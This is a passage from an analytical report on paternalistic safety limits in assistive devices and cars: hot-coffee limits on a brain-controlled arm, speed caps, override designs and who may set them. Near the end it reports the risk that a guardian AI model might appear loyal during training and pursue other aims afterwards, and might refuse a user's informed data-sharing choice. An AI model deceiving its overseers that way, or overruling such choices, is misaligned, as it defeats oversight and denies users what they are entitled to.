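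The barrier example shows that more chances to do wrong are not always better, but Brownsword doesn't think they are. The philosopher Joel Feinberg gives a more direct answer in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*. He agreed that people can hardly develop praiseworthy character when the law forces them to behave well. He thought this made a dilemma for laws against harmless immorality, but not for laws against harmful acts, which exist to protect the victims. Speeding is a harmful act, so laws against it don't raise this dilemma.

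Brownsword's own discussion of surveillance also weakens the objection to a cap. He concludes that even if technology is used only to catch offenders, most people will obey out of fear once punishment becomes nearly certain. A road with a camera on every lamp post would therefore give drivers little more chance to show virtue than a road full of capped cars.

His other compromise is to make only the most serious crimes impossible by design. That protects people's lives, but it removes the choice where the moral reasons are strongest. He finds no comfortable position between the two extremes and says he has reached no decisive conclusion. Elsewhere, according to *Need for speed?*, he fears that technologies such as the limiter are a first step towards a society like the one in George Orwell's *1984*.

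*Need for speed?* calls this fear speculative. States already regulate the design of many products and install street barriers without becoming dictatorships. Whether a society is totalitarian depends mostly on what its laws require, and a government could raise speed limits at the same time as making limiters compulsory. Smids likewise argues that accepting this technology does not commit anyone to accepting many others.

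They are right that one limiter doesn't logically require the next, but the combined effect of many limiters can also be a worry. Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, concludes that moving from law to technological management will reduce human agency in the world. A car that can enforce the speed limit with a camera could soon enforce a following distance, and then a ban on overtaking near schools. Each of these restrictions might pass the four conditions by itself, but none of the conditions measures how much the driver has already lost in total.

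### Harm to the user

A care home that keeps hot coffee from the woman for her own good is acting paternalistically, and philosophers distinguish two positions on when that is acceptable. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) defines soft paternalism as the view that interference is acceptable only when the person has not chosen the action in a substantially voluntary way. Hard paternalism also accepts interference when the choice is informed and voluntary. The term is unrelated to hard limits, since a limit that the woman cannot override may have a soft paternalist motive, while repeated warnings about her coffee may have a hard paternalist motive if she is competent, even though she can ignore them.

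Mill's example of a damaged bridge illustrates soft paternalism. A man is about to walk onto a bridge that will collapse, and in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back by force, because he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows about the damage and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let him.

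Feinberg turned this into a rule for the state. In the wording quoted in *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980), the state may prevent conduct that harms only the person concerned when that conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when it needs to intervene temporarily to find out whether it is. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) describes his view that a competent person is sovereign over voluntary choices that affect only themselves, much as a country is over its territory. In his view, neither the size of the harm nor the mildness of the coercion makes a difference.

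By this standard the woman should have her coffee, because she knows the risk and has decided to take it.

Critics find Feinberg's threshold too abrupt. If a person's choice falls just short of voluntary, the danger to her can be a decisive reason to interfere, but if the choice is slightly more voluntary, the same danger is no reason at all. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin takes a less absolute view in *Paternalism*. He finds two arguments in Mill for leaving people alone. The first, that doing so has good consequences, supports only a presumption against interference, because interference sometimes has better results. The second, that free choice is valuable in itself, also leaves exceptions, since some choices destroy a person's ability to make later ones, as in the case of selling oneself into slavery, which Mill himself would not allow.

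Dworkin accepts some restrictions on competent adults, chiefly on decisions that are dangerous and hard to reverse. He compares these restrictions to an insurance policy that rational people would take out against their own lapses. He also holds that if the state can achieve its aim without restricting liberty, it must do so, even at greater expense.

This makes the exact temperature limit important for the woman. A sip at 65 °C may scald her tongue, which would heal, but she could lose an eye if a mug of water straight from the kettle tipped over her face. Dworkin's reasoning gives some support to a limit of 90 °C but little to one of 60 °C. Even for a 90 °C limit, the installer would first have to explain why a cup with a lid and a spout wouldn't be enough.

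Dworkin also separates pure paternalism, which restricts only the people it protects, from impure paternalism, which restricts others as well. A law forbidding manufacturers to sell assistive arms that can lift hot drinks would be impure, because it would restrict a company to protect its customers. Such a law is harder to defend than it may appear, even though it threatens no user with punishment, because the company never chose to run the risk.

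Legal scholar Thaddeus Pope defends hard paternalism under seven conditions, and he lists the claim that people are the best judges of their own interests among the strongest objections to it. This objection has real force against the installer, who doesn't know how much the woman enjoys her coffee. It has less force on how often the arm spills, because he may have seen a hundred arms and she has seen one. He should tell her what he knows about the arm, but his expertise doesn't extend to whether the coffee is worth the risk of a spill.

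### Doubt that the user meant the command

Someone using a brain-controlled arm is like the man at the bridge, because in both cases an onlooker can't be sure that the movement matches the person's wishes. Decoders make mistakes. If the woman wanted the cup back on the table and the arm is bringing it to her face, even Feinberg could not object to stopping the arm, because doing so carries out her will.

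But doubt about what the user wants justifies only the delay needed to find out. The arm could halt at 20 cm and ask whether she wants the cup. A clear confirmation removes the doubt, so a limit that stays in place afterwards needs some other justification.

Getting a clear confirmation can be difficult. Suppose the decoder wrongly reports "bring the cup" one time in ten. If its errors were independent, asking again would reduce the chance of a false confirmation to one in a hundred. But if the decoder misreads a person's brain activity once, it may well misread it again. This woman can say yes aloud, because only her arms are paralysed. Someone who can neither speak nor move may have to give the second answer through the same unreliable channel as the first. The doubt can then persist, which strengthens the case for a longer-lasting limit.

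A driver's foot can slip onto the wrong pedal, which is a reason for a car to react to sudden acceleration in a car park. That risk doesn't justify capping the speed of a driver who has held 60 km/h for five minutes and is obviously doing so on purpose.

### Doubt that the user is competent

The woman might mean a command but be in no condition to give it, because she has a high fever or a new painkiller has confused her. *Liberty-Limiting Principles and Justifications for Law*, a set of lecture notes on Feinberg, lists misinformation, neurosis and clouded judgement among the things that make a choice non-voluntary. Others may then hold the person back until she shows that the choice is voluntary, but they should not judge whether it is wise. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales has a similar rule, that an unwise decision does not by itself show that someone is unable to decide.

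Feinberg allowed that a risk may be so unreasonable that onlookers can presume the choice is non-voluntary. An installer who thinks drinking hot coffee is foolish could use this to infer that anyone who wants it must be confused. That inference might be sound for someone who asks the arm to pour boiling water into her mouth, but it is absurd for a drink that millions of people have with breakfast.

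Competence also varies from one decision to another and from day to day, which a fixed rule cannot reflect. If a resident with dementia no longer understands that steam means heat, the care home has a good reason to limit that resident's arm, and to check again if the condition changes, but no reason to limit every resident's arm. Paralysis is not evidence about a person's judgement. Some staff may find it easier to doubt a person who answers slowly through a machine, so the burden of proof should fall on staff.

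### The dignity of risk

In 1972 Robert Perske, an American who worked with people with intellectual disabilities, published an essay on the "dignity of risk". He argued that ordinary life includes risk, and that carers who remove all of it also remove part of a person's dignity and chance to grow. The phrase is now also used in the care of older people and people with physical disabilities.

The idea suggests testing a limit on an assistive device by considering whether anyone would stop a non-disabled person from taking the same risk. This might be called the equal-risk test. Cafés sell coffee hotter than 65 °C, and no one stops customers from drinking it. The 60 °C rule exists because the woman drinks with a machine, which is easy to restrict.

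She may not be taking "the same risk" as a café customer, because she cannot pull away from spilled coffee or wipe it off, and her arm may also spill more often. If, to invent some numbers, a non-disabled adult spills a drink on themselves once in 10,000 cups and the arm does so once in 500, each cup is twenty times as likely to spill on her. It would be fairer to compare the size of the risk instead of the activity, and to ask whether non-disabled adults may take other risks that large for as little benefit. They may deep-fry food and ride motorcycles, so the rule probably still fails.

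The test can expose unequal treatment, but passing it does not justify a limit. A government that made every kettle in the country stop at 60 °C would treat everyone equally, but it would still need to give them a reason for the limit.

The manufacturer has a better reply, which is that its own machine would tip the cup, whereas a friend who watches the woman spill her coffee has not burned her. A nurse may decline to pour hot coffee into a patient's mouth even if the patient asks, and a company may likewise object to its arm doing so. The company may also have to pay damages. In 1994 a New Mexico jury found McDonald's 80% responsible for the burns Stella Liebeck suffered when she spilled its coffee in her lap, even though McDonald's had only handed her the cup.

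This argument is strongest when the machine is at fault. If the arm jerks or the decoder misreads a command, the company is responsible for the defect and should make the arm steadier or slower near the face until it is reliable. The argument is much weaker if the arm does exactly what a well-informed user asked. Then the company is mainly protecting itself from a lawsuit, which is a legitimate interest, but it shouldn't describe this as protecting the user's safety. The restriction also limits the woman more than a café's refusal to serve hot coffee limits its customers, because they can go to another café and she has no other arm to use.

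### What people in a nursing home wanted

People who live and work with assistive machines may not sort their reasons this way. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) examined a planned robot that would remind residents of a Swiss nursing home about therapy sessions and walk them there. The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews, participants looked at 14 values printed on cards and picked the three that mattered most for each of the robot's tasks. Some also joined focus groups, and in one group, residents watched a real robot demonstrate parts of the job.

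Every group agreed that a resident's refusal of therapy should stand, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try persuasion first. Caregivers and therapists wanted to know about irregular events, and therapists also asked for a message when someone refused.

The groups disagreed about the walk back. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone, one of them to avoid burdening the robot. Caregivers feared that residents who misjudge danger would fall or go missing. "In this case, safety comes first," one caregiver said. Zhong and Schmiedel also cite earlier focus groups in several countries, in which participants ranked autonomy above other values except when safety was at risk.

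Participants mentioned safety more often than autonomy, but that is weak evidence that they valued safety more. Zhong and Schmiedel point out that autonomy came up mostly when a resident refused therapy, while a fall could happen at any stage. The study covered five residents in a single home, so it can show that such conflicts arise and what people say about them, but not how common each view is. Even a majority of sincerely concerned caregivers would not have the authority to overrule a competent resident.

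Zhong and Schmiedel propose that, for the walk back, the robot should negotiate with the resident, accept the resident's decision and then notify staff, who can step in if necessary. They did not test this. The advantage is that any restriction is left to a person, who can look at the resident and listen to an explanation, which a fixed rule can't do. But the robot would also be reporting on residents, and Zhong and Schmiedel warn that sharing information about residents' condition without consent could make them feel watched.

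The woman's arm could work in a similar way. It could alert her that the coffee is at 65 °C, bring it if she still wants it, and message an aide. She gains something over the 60 °C rule if the aide may take the cup away only when he has a specific reason to think she is confused, but not if he may do so whenever he disagrees with her.

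## Choosing between a warning, resistance, an overridable block and an absolute block

Suppose the woman and her installer agree that the arm should do something about very hot drinks. With a warning, the arm would announce the temperature and carry on. With resistance, it would slow down near her face, so that she has to keep up the command for longer. An overridable block would stop the arm until she lifts the block, and an absolute block would stop it with no way for her to override it. For a car going above 50 km/h, the equivalents are a beep, a pedal that pushes back against the driver's foot, a 50 km/h cap that the driver can lift by pressing a button, and a cap that the driver can't lift.

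Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, calls an intervention that the driver can override "soft protection" and one that the driver cannot override "hard protection". The terms used for hospital software are similar but have slightly different meanings. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* counts a block as a "hard stop" even if a call to a pharmacist can lift it, whereas this report would class that block as overridable.

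### How each degree works and fails

A warning leaves the device's behaviour unchanged, so it fails whenever the user doesn't act on it. Inagaki notes that a driver may have too little time, be distracted, or disregard the alarm after reasonably misunderstanding it. Too many warnings can also lead users to ignore them, as the woman probably would if the arm announced "hot" over every cup of tea. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, many of which had no clinical relevance. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, warn that excessive alerts can lead doctors to override important ones along with trivial ones.

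Resistance makes an action harder without ruling it out. In *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, Muslim and Itoh used a driving simulator to study drivers who start to change lanes into the path of another car. One system stiffened the steering wheel, raising its friction from 1 to 9.6 newton-metres, though a determined driver could still turn it. Another disconnected the wheel and took over the steering. Ten drivers used each system and ten drove without help, and each driver faced four hazards. Drivers crashed in 27 of 40 cases without help, in 10 of 40 with the stiff wheel, and in none with the disconnected wheel.

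How firm resistance feels depends on the user's strength. A steering wheel that most drivers can overpower may be an absolute block for someone with weak arms. The user of a brain-controlled arm has nothing to push against. Its designers could require a longer or steadier signal instead, but the steadiness of the signal may depend more on how well the decoder is working that day than on how much the user wants to make the movement.

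An overridable block stops an action until the user takes a separate step to release it. New York City fitted about 500 municipal vehicles with a speed limiter that drivers can suspend for 15 seconds with a dashboard button. Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2024), in *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation Analysis and Findings*, found that the share of driving time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 64%, while it rose by about 10% in similar vehicles without the limiter. In the first 50 vehicles, according to Government Fleet, drivers pressed the button about 600 times in 133,400 miles, or roughly once every 220 miles, mostly in the early weeks. But the limiter mostly did not intervene until drivers were about 11 mph over the limit, so they had little need to press the button, and as employees in vehicles that the city tracks, they had some reason to avoid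 pressing it.

A nurse who programs an unusual dose into a hospital infusion pump may hit a soft limit, which she can override by confirming, or a hard limit, which she cannot. In *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026), Souza, Mourad and colleagues, all employees of the pump manufacturer Baxter, analysed 13.7 million infusions and found that clinicians overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts. Many of those overrides may have been right, since routine dose adjustments can set off alerts. But someone who confirms more than nine alerts in ten may also confirm a dangerous dose out of habit.

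A disabled user may be unable to reach the override. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a home robot with a stop button on its head, where a researcher or caregiver can press it. A release button there would be useless to the woman when she is alone.

Speech can be a better channel. Xiao and Cossovich (2026), in *VoiceGuard*, built a wheelchair-mounted arm that halted on all 20 spoken "stop" commands, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds after the end of the word. At 20 cm/s, an arm would travel about 4 cm in that time. The testers were laboratory members, and a detector might respond less reliably to slurred speech. The same word should not both stop the arm and release a limit. The release should be harder to trigger by accident, because a false release could bring scalding coffee to her face, while a false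 "stop" interrupts a drink.

An absolute block prevents careless overrides, but the user cannot correct its mistakes. In an earlier experiment, Muslim and Itoh included hazards that neither steering system could detect, such as a car approaching fast from behind. Drivers crashed in 43 of 96 cases with the disconnected wheel and 39 of 96 with the stiff one, so the absolute block lost its advantage. Inagaki's *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できるか* (2018), a Japanese text on whether machines can prevent accidents caused by human error, describes a worse case. A full petrol tanker brakes suddenly, and the driver behind it cannot stop in time. If the car has blocked a lane change because another vehicle is approaching from behind, the driver cannot take the only way around the tanker.

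Wrong blocks have delayed treatment in hospitals. Penn Medicine describes a trial of a "nearly hard stop" against prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that interacts with it. Clinicians responded as intended 57.2% of the time, compared with 13.5% in the control group. After six months, the university's review board ended the trial because four patients had experienced delays in getting a drug they needed, though none was harmed.

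People also find ways around absolute blocks. A nurse stopped by an infusion pump's hard limit can program the infusion by hand, outside the drug library (the pump's list of drugs and safe doses). *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* cites departments that bypassed the library 34% of the time, partly because some limits were too strict. If the arm is blocked, the woman might ask a visitor to hold the cup, which could be safer than using the arm or much less safe.

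### What the choice depends on

The more severe and lasting the harm, the stronger the case for a firm limit, so boiling water justifies a firmer one than coffee at 65 °C. But a wrong block can also do lasting harm, as in the tanker example, so a designer has to compare the worst result of acting with the worst result of refusing. It also matters who would suffer, because the woman has a claim to decide about her own burns that a driver doesn't have about a pedestrian's injuries.

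Designers can easily overestimate how often a block will be right. Suppose the arm checks 1,000 cups, ten of which are dangerously hot. Its sensor catches all ten but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 990, or about ten safe cups. About half of its blocks are therefore wrong, even though the sensor reads 99% of the cups correctly.

Figures on how often hard blocks are correct are rare because someone has to examine each block. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* describes a manual review of 20 of the 160 attempts to exceed a pump's hard maximum. Fifteen were true discrepancies. The other five could have come from staff running the pump fast to fill its tubing, which needs a high rate but isn't a dosing error. Souza and colleagues count every hard-limit alert as a "good catch", so their finding that hard limits supply 68% of good catches doesn't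 show how many of the blocks were correct.

The choice also depends on how much time is available. Automatic emergency braking lasts a few seconds, and Inagaki doubts that a driver could judge the system's performance and intervene in that time. A warning may come too late, and the driver may be unable to use an override in time. When there are minutes to spare, the device can warn or ask before it blocks anything. Inagaki recommends that the car first help the driver to see the danger, then warn, and act only if the driver doesn't respond or little time is left.

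Drivers do not consistently prefer one type of protection. Inagaki notes that they sometimes prefer soft protection, even though it prevents fewer errors. But *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) found that drivers in a simulator accepted a hard steering block as readily as a warning or a steering wheel that became harder to turn, and the block prevented more collisions than the stiffer wheel. *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai) found that drivers accepted automatic action as long as it couldn't surprise them. Drivers might become less tolerant after several months of wrong blocks on real roads.

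### When an override is worth having

A simple model can combine most of these factors. All the figures in it are invented. It compares an overridable block with an absolute one, using six quantities:

- p is the chance that a block is correct, meaning that the danger is really there.
- H is the average harm that a correct block prevents.
- C is the average cost of a wrong block.
- r is the share of wrong blocks that the user overrides.
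- s is the share of correct blocks that the user overrides.
- A is the value given to the user's having the final say.

H is an average because a real danger doesn't always cause an injury. If one in 500 hot cups spills, H is 1/500 of the harm of a spill.

The two designs have the same result whenever the user leaves the block in place, so only the overrides matter. Overriding a wrong block saves C and adds A. Overriding a correct block lets the harm H happen, but the user still had the final say, so the net loss is H − A. The overridable block is better when

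(1 − p) · r · (C + A) > p · s · (H − A)

Let H be 50, C be 10, r be 0.8 and s be 0.05, so that the user overrides most wrong blocks and few correct ones. If p is 0.9 and A is 0, the gain per block is 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8 and the loss is 0.9 × 0.05 × 50 = 2.25. The absolute block wins. A less accurate device, or a higher value for A, reverses the result:

| p | A | Gain from overriding wrong blocks | Loss from overriding correct blocks | Better design |
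|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.25 | Absolute block |
| 0.6 | 0 | 3.2 | 1.5 | Overridable block |
| 0.9 | 15 | 2.0 | 1.575 | Overridable block |

The two designs tie when A is zero and about 76% of blocks are correct, or when p is 0.9 and A is 11.6.

The user's judgement matters as much as the device's accuracy. When A is zero, the condition becomes

r / s > pH / ((1 − p)C)

The left side is the rate at which the user overrides wrong blocks divided by the rate at which they override correct ones, which is 16 in this example. For the overridable block to be better, this ratio must exceed 45 at p = 0.9, but only 7.5 at p = 0.6. Someone who overrides 90% of all blocks out of habit has a ratio of 1, so the absolute block is better in both cases.

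A slow or awkward override lowers both r and s. If it lowers them by the same proportion, the same design is still better, but by a smaller margin. So if an override is worth having but the woman can hardly operate it, the designer should make it easier to use rather than treat her low rate of overriding as evidence that she doesn't need it.

Rare emergencies can account for most of the average harm from wrong blocks. Suppose that one wrong block in a hundred traps a driver behind a tanker, with a harm of 5,000, and each of the others has a harm of 10. The average, C, then rises to about 60, and the override is better by 4.8 to 2.25, even at p = 0.9 with A at zero. But this assumes that the driver can override 80% of wrong blocks, even behind the tanker, where there is hardly any time.

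No experiment can measure A, because it depends on a moral view. Someone who holds the harm principle would set it to zero for a limit that protects pedestrians, because on that view a driver's authority over his own life doesn't extend to risks that other people bear. C still counts, because a wrong block still delays him. One could object that overriding a wrong block endangers nobody, so A should count in those cases. With A at 15 for wrong blocks only and p at 0.9, the gain is 2.0 and the loss is 2.25, so the absolute block is still the better choice.

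When the woman alone bears the risk, A might be large. If it exceeds H, the loss becomes negative and allowing the override is always the better choice. But anyone who regards certain rights as absolute would refuse to weigh A against H at all. If she is sovereign over such choices, as Feinberg held, no amount of harm to herself can outweigh her choice, whereas in the model a harm of 70 would outweigh a choice valued at 60. Similarly, someone who thinks pedestrians have an absolute right not to be put in danger would not set that right aside for any amount of saved driving time. People who hold either view might still use the model to choose between designs that respect the right.

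### Designs in between

Confirmation adds one deliberate step before the device acts. It works best when the device rarely requests it, because people learn to say yes to routine questions without thinking. Xiao and Cossovich's robotic arm prompts the user only when a request is incomplete or ambiguous. If the user says "Bring that," for example, a spoken prompt tells them to name the object. The arm rejects requests that exceed its speed or reach limits without prompting the user.

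A system can also require effort to confirm an override. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hospital system in which doctors had to phone the laboratory to order a duplicate test. They overrode 3% of the blocks, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, though that figure leaves out the doctors' time on the phone. Effort discourages justified overrides as well as careless ones. If the woman had to phone the installer for every cup, she would probably give up on hot coffee, whether or not the limit was sensible.

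A delay gives users time to change their minds or cancel a command the system misread. It suits decisions that are hard to reverse but not urgent, such as permanently deleting a safety limit. But a delay is inconvenient in everyday tasks, such as lifting a cup of coffee with a robotic arm, and it would be dangerous if a car imposed one before letting its driver swerve.

With a time-limited release, the block returns by itself, so nobody has to remember to switch it back on. New York's 15-second release is long enough for merging onto a highway, one of the uses the city had in mind, but it is poorly suited to an urgent drive to hospital. At 70 km/h a car covers about 290 metres in 15 seconds, so the driver would have to press the button more than 30 times in 10 km.

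LUCI, an add-on that slows or stops a power wheelchair before obstacles and drop-offs, has a release that lets the user override it for 20 seconds. According to the maker, users might need this to push something open with the footplate or press the chair against a surface for a safe transfer (Mobility Management, 2021). In the maker's tests, also reported in Mobility Management, the system had a false-positive rate of about 4% that would force an experienced user to override it. A timer is a poor choice for drinking because the 20 seconds could run out while the cup is at the woman's lips. A release that lasts for one cup would work better.

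Limits can also vary with place or task. Muslim and Itoh tested a system that stiffened the wheel by different amounts depending on where the other car was, and took over the steering only if that car was in the driver's blind spot. Drivers crashed in 5 of 40 cases, halfway between the results for the stiff wheel and the absolute block, and they trusted the varying system more than the absolute block. But people find a changing limit harder to predict. In a further experiment, 42 drivers practised with the varying system in three weekly sessions, and their crashes fell from 26 in 168 cases to none. They met the same four kinds of hazard each time, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the test.

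A location-based limit can also be wrong if the device miscalculates its location. New York's limiter sometimes applied the speed limit of a road above or beside the vehicle, until staff corrected those areas by hand. The device should therefore show which limit it is applying and why. Farhadi and colleagues warn that frequently overriding a user's commands without clear justification frustrates the user and erodes trust.

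Finally, a device can carry out a request in a slower, safer way instead of refusing it. The arm could bring the 65 °C coffee in a lidded cup at a quarter of its normal speed, keeping the cup level and away from her lap. A safe mode is also useful when a sensor fails. If LUCI's advanced protection fails, the chair stops, but the user can then turn LUCI off and drive on unassisted, according to Mobility Management. When New York's limiter loses its GPS signal and can't determine the speed limit, it either stops limiting the vehicle or applies a preset top speed. The preset has to suit the road, because a vehicle held to 50 km/h while joining a motorway is in more danger than one that keeps up with the traffic.

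## Deciding who may set, lift and contest a limit

Someone had to choose the preset speed for New York's limiter, and someone chose 60 °C for the woman's arm. Someone can also lift a limit, and someone may be able to make the others reconsider it. In the woman's case, the installer enters the rule and can delete it, while she can only ask for it to be changed.

### What each party knows and wants

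| Party | What they know | What they want | To whom they answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmaker | Injury figures for the whole population | Fewer injuries, and votes | Voters and courts |
| Manufacturer | How often the device fails across all its users | Sales, and few lawsuits | Shareholders, regulators and courts |
| Clinician | The user's health, and how badly an injury would affect it | The patient's health, and no blame | The patient, a professional body and courts |
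| Carer | The user's habits and state of mind today | The user's safety, and a manageable workload | An employer, relatives or nobody |
| Insurer | How often injuries happen and what they cost | Smaller payouts | Shareholders and regulators |
| User | What the activity is worth to them | To live as they choose | Anyone they endanger |

Nobody in the table knows enough to set the woman's limit alone, but only she knows how much hot coffee matters to her. That is a reason to let her decide and require the others to supply the facts. A speed cap protects pedestrians as well as drivers, and pedestrians can't negotiate with each driver. Unlike a car company, a legislature is accountable to both groups.

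A manufacturer that sets limits alone will tend to make them too strict, because a customer who gets burned may sue, while one who drinks lukewarm coffee for years will probably only complain. Some of the manufacturer's power is also hard to take back. *The Interplay of Computing, Ethics, and Policy in Brain-Computer Interface Design* (Ugur, Pothukuchi and Bhattacharjee, 2024) points out that if a BCI's hardware gives users no way to identify themselves, they may be unable to access their own data even if they later gain the right to. A right to change a limit could fail for the same reason. The paper also cites trial participants who lost their implants because the manufacturers went out of business, although some had offered to take on all the risk.

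The carer would be the first to notice if the woman became confused, but also cleans up the spills and so may want to limit the arm for convenience. An inspector may ask why a care home resident's arm has a limit, but possibly nobody will ask in a private house. Pettit's worry about unchecked power seems most pressing there, even if the carer is kind.

An insurer can impose a limit without forbidding anything. It might charge a driver less if his car has a cap, or refuse to pay for a robotic arm that lacks the 60 °C rule. The driver can decline the cap if he can afford the normal premium, but a woman who can't buy an arm herself must accept the rule or go without the arm.

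### Limits that people set for themselves

In a Ulysses contract, a person asks others in advance to override what he or she later says. The name comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Some people with bipolar disorder similarly ask in writing for treatment during a future manic episode, even if they refuse it then. In a 2021 British survey by Tania Gergel and colleagues, about four in five respondents with the disorder supported the idea.

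Ulysses foresaw that he would beg to be untied, and his order lapsed once the ship had passed the Sirens. When the woman requested the 60 °C rule after her spill, she didn't foresee asking for hotter coffee, and she set no end to the rule. If she now asks for coffee at 65 °C, she has changed her mind, and the installer should delete the rule, because programming her earlier wish into a machine doesn't give it priority over her later one.

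Suppose instead that she gets infections that leave her confused for days, and that she has twice scalded herself while confused. While well, she signs a statement asking the installer to keep the rule during any such episode, whatever she says then. A month later she has a fever and demands hot tea. Her earlier wish should count, because she knew what the episodes were like and was deciding about this situation. Once she recovers, that reason for ignoring her current wishes no longer applies.

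Confusion can't be the only ground for holding someone to an earlier wish, though. A driver who asks for a speed cap because he speeds when he is late will still be lucid when he is late and wants it removed. If a competent later wish always won at once, Ulysses contracts would be useless against ordinary temptation. A delay helps. Online gamblers in Britain can lower their deposit limit immediately but have to wait 24 hours to raise it. A car could treat its owner's cap the same way, and lift it if he still wants it gone the next day. He would also need an immediate release for emergencies, such as a bleeding passenger, that he wasn't thinking about when he asked for the cap. He could abuse that release, but he could check a log to see how often he did.

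It is less clear whether people should be able to bind themselves permanently. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. He signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Years later he does ask, because his values have changed and not because he is confused or tempted. One reason for his wife to keep her promise is that the peasants would get the land, but nobody else benefits from the rule that keeps the woman's coffee lukewarm. If she is clear-headed and repeats her request after a delay, the rule should end, even if she once wrote that it never should.

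A person with dementia may have a consistent new wish even though she can no longer weigh it. For example, a lifelong vegetarian who had her assistive arm programmed never to bring her meat might now ask for sausages every day. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that when people lose competence, their earlier decisions about how their lives should go keep their authority. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that people with dementia may no longer have the concerns behind those decisions, and that others should attend to the interests they have now. Both views allow a limit on boiling water, because a scald would hurt her whatever she used to believe. Dresser's view seems better in the case of the sausages if refusing them upsets her every day, though relatives who remember her convictions may disagree.

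Much then depends on how others judge competence. The Mental Capacity Act presumes that an adult can decide. To show otherwise, an assessor has to find that she cannot understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or cannot communicate a decision. In the coffee example, the assessor might ask what could happen if the cup tipped, return to the question twenty minutes later, and ask why the drink is worth the risk to her, though the assessor doesn't have to like her reason.

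If she answers through a BCI, a wrong answer may be a decoding error. The assessor should include questions with known answers, ask each question in different forms so that the right answer is sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no", and use another channel, such as eye movements, if she has one. The assessor should not be someone who would have to clean up the spill or pay for the burn.

### A duty of loyalty for AI in brain devices

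Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) argue that BCI users depend on their devices in an unusual way, because users can't check how a model has interpreted their brain signals, and the model may act within milliseconds on activity they are unaware of. They propose extending fiduciary duties to brain foundation models, which learn general patterns from many brain recordings and then adapt to particular tasks. Fiduciaries, such as doctors, lawyers and trustees, hold power over someone else's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit.

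Such a model would owe its user three duties. Loyalty means never putting profit or a third party's interests above the user's welfare, and disclosing conflicts of interest. Care means competent design, testing and monitoring, as well as support for the user's ability to make informed decisions. Confidentiality means exposing as little brain data as possible and sharing it only with informed consent.

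A separate guardian model would check each action or data transfer the main model proposed and block or redirect any that broke these duties. For instance, if brain activity suggested that the woman was about to reach for her cup, the guardian would let the interface become more sensitive to her next command but wouldn't let the arm move until she consciously intended it to.

A guardian that the user cannot override is itself a hard limit, so someone has to control it too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues name ethicists, doctors and lawyers as people who could score its decisions in training, but not users. They admit that a model might learn to appear loyal during training and pursue something else afterwards. They also see a risk of paternalism, since a guardian might refuse to share a user's brain data with a recipient it rated untrustworthy, even after she had weighed the risk herself. They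 suggest that the guardian should warn the user, or pause and ask questions if it detects confusion, and that users should be able to overrule it.

Their draft law is less clear on this point. It would bind the business that handles the brain data, and it refers to the consumer's "best interests" and "welfare". An installer could cite either phrase to keep the 60 °C rule, but not if his duty were to follow her considered wishes.

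Loyalty to the user can also conflict with duties to other people. In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized an earlier proposal to treat online platforms as fiduciaries, noting that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit when users lose. In response to this problem, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose company forms that let directors weigh other interests, and independent trusts to hold the brain data. A loyal device should clearly refuse to give the data to an advertiser. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also mention that police demands could lead a model to leak protected information, but they don't settle when a lawful demand should prevail.

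Ugur and colleagues leave open whether a BCI that detects an intention to do harm should log it, report it or ignore it. Human fiduciaries have duties to outsiders. In the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist may have to protect someone whom a patient threatens. But that therapist had heard the patient talk, whereas a BCI would have only a decoder's uncertain estimate of the user's intention. The arm can protect a child on the woman's lap by blocking a command to swing a hot cup over the child, without reporting what she might have been thinking.

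Ugur and colleagues ask whether a BCI should alert a doctor to a dangerous medical condition that it wasn't built to detect. This case is easier because the woman can decide in advance, while she is well, whether she wants the alert.

### What the law requires

EU law gives most of the duties to manufacturers. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the EU's main law on medical devices, requires them to control risks first through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and last through warnings and training. That order favours a built-in limit over a warning label. But manufacturers need to reduce risks only as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefits and risks, and they must consider the physical condition of disabled users when they guard against errors. A company could therefore defend an overridable limit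 by arguing that an absolute one removes part of the arm's benefit. It is uncertain whether a regulator would count hot coffee as a benefit, and these rules give the woman no right to lift the limit.

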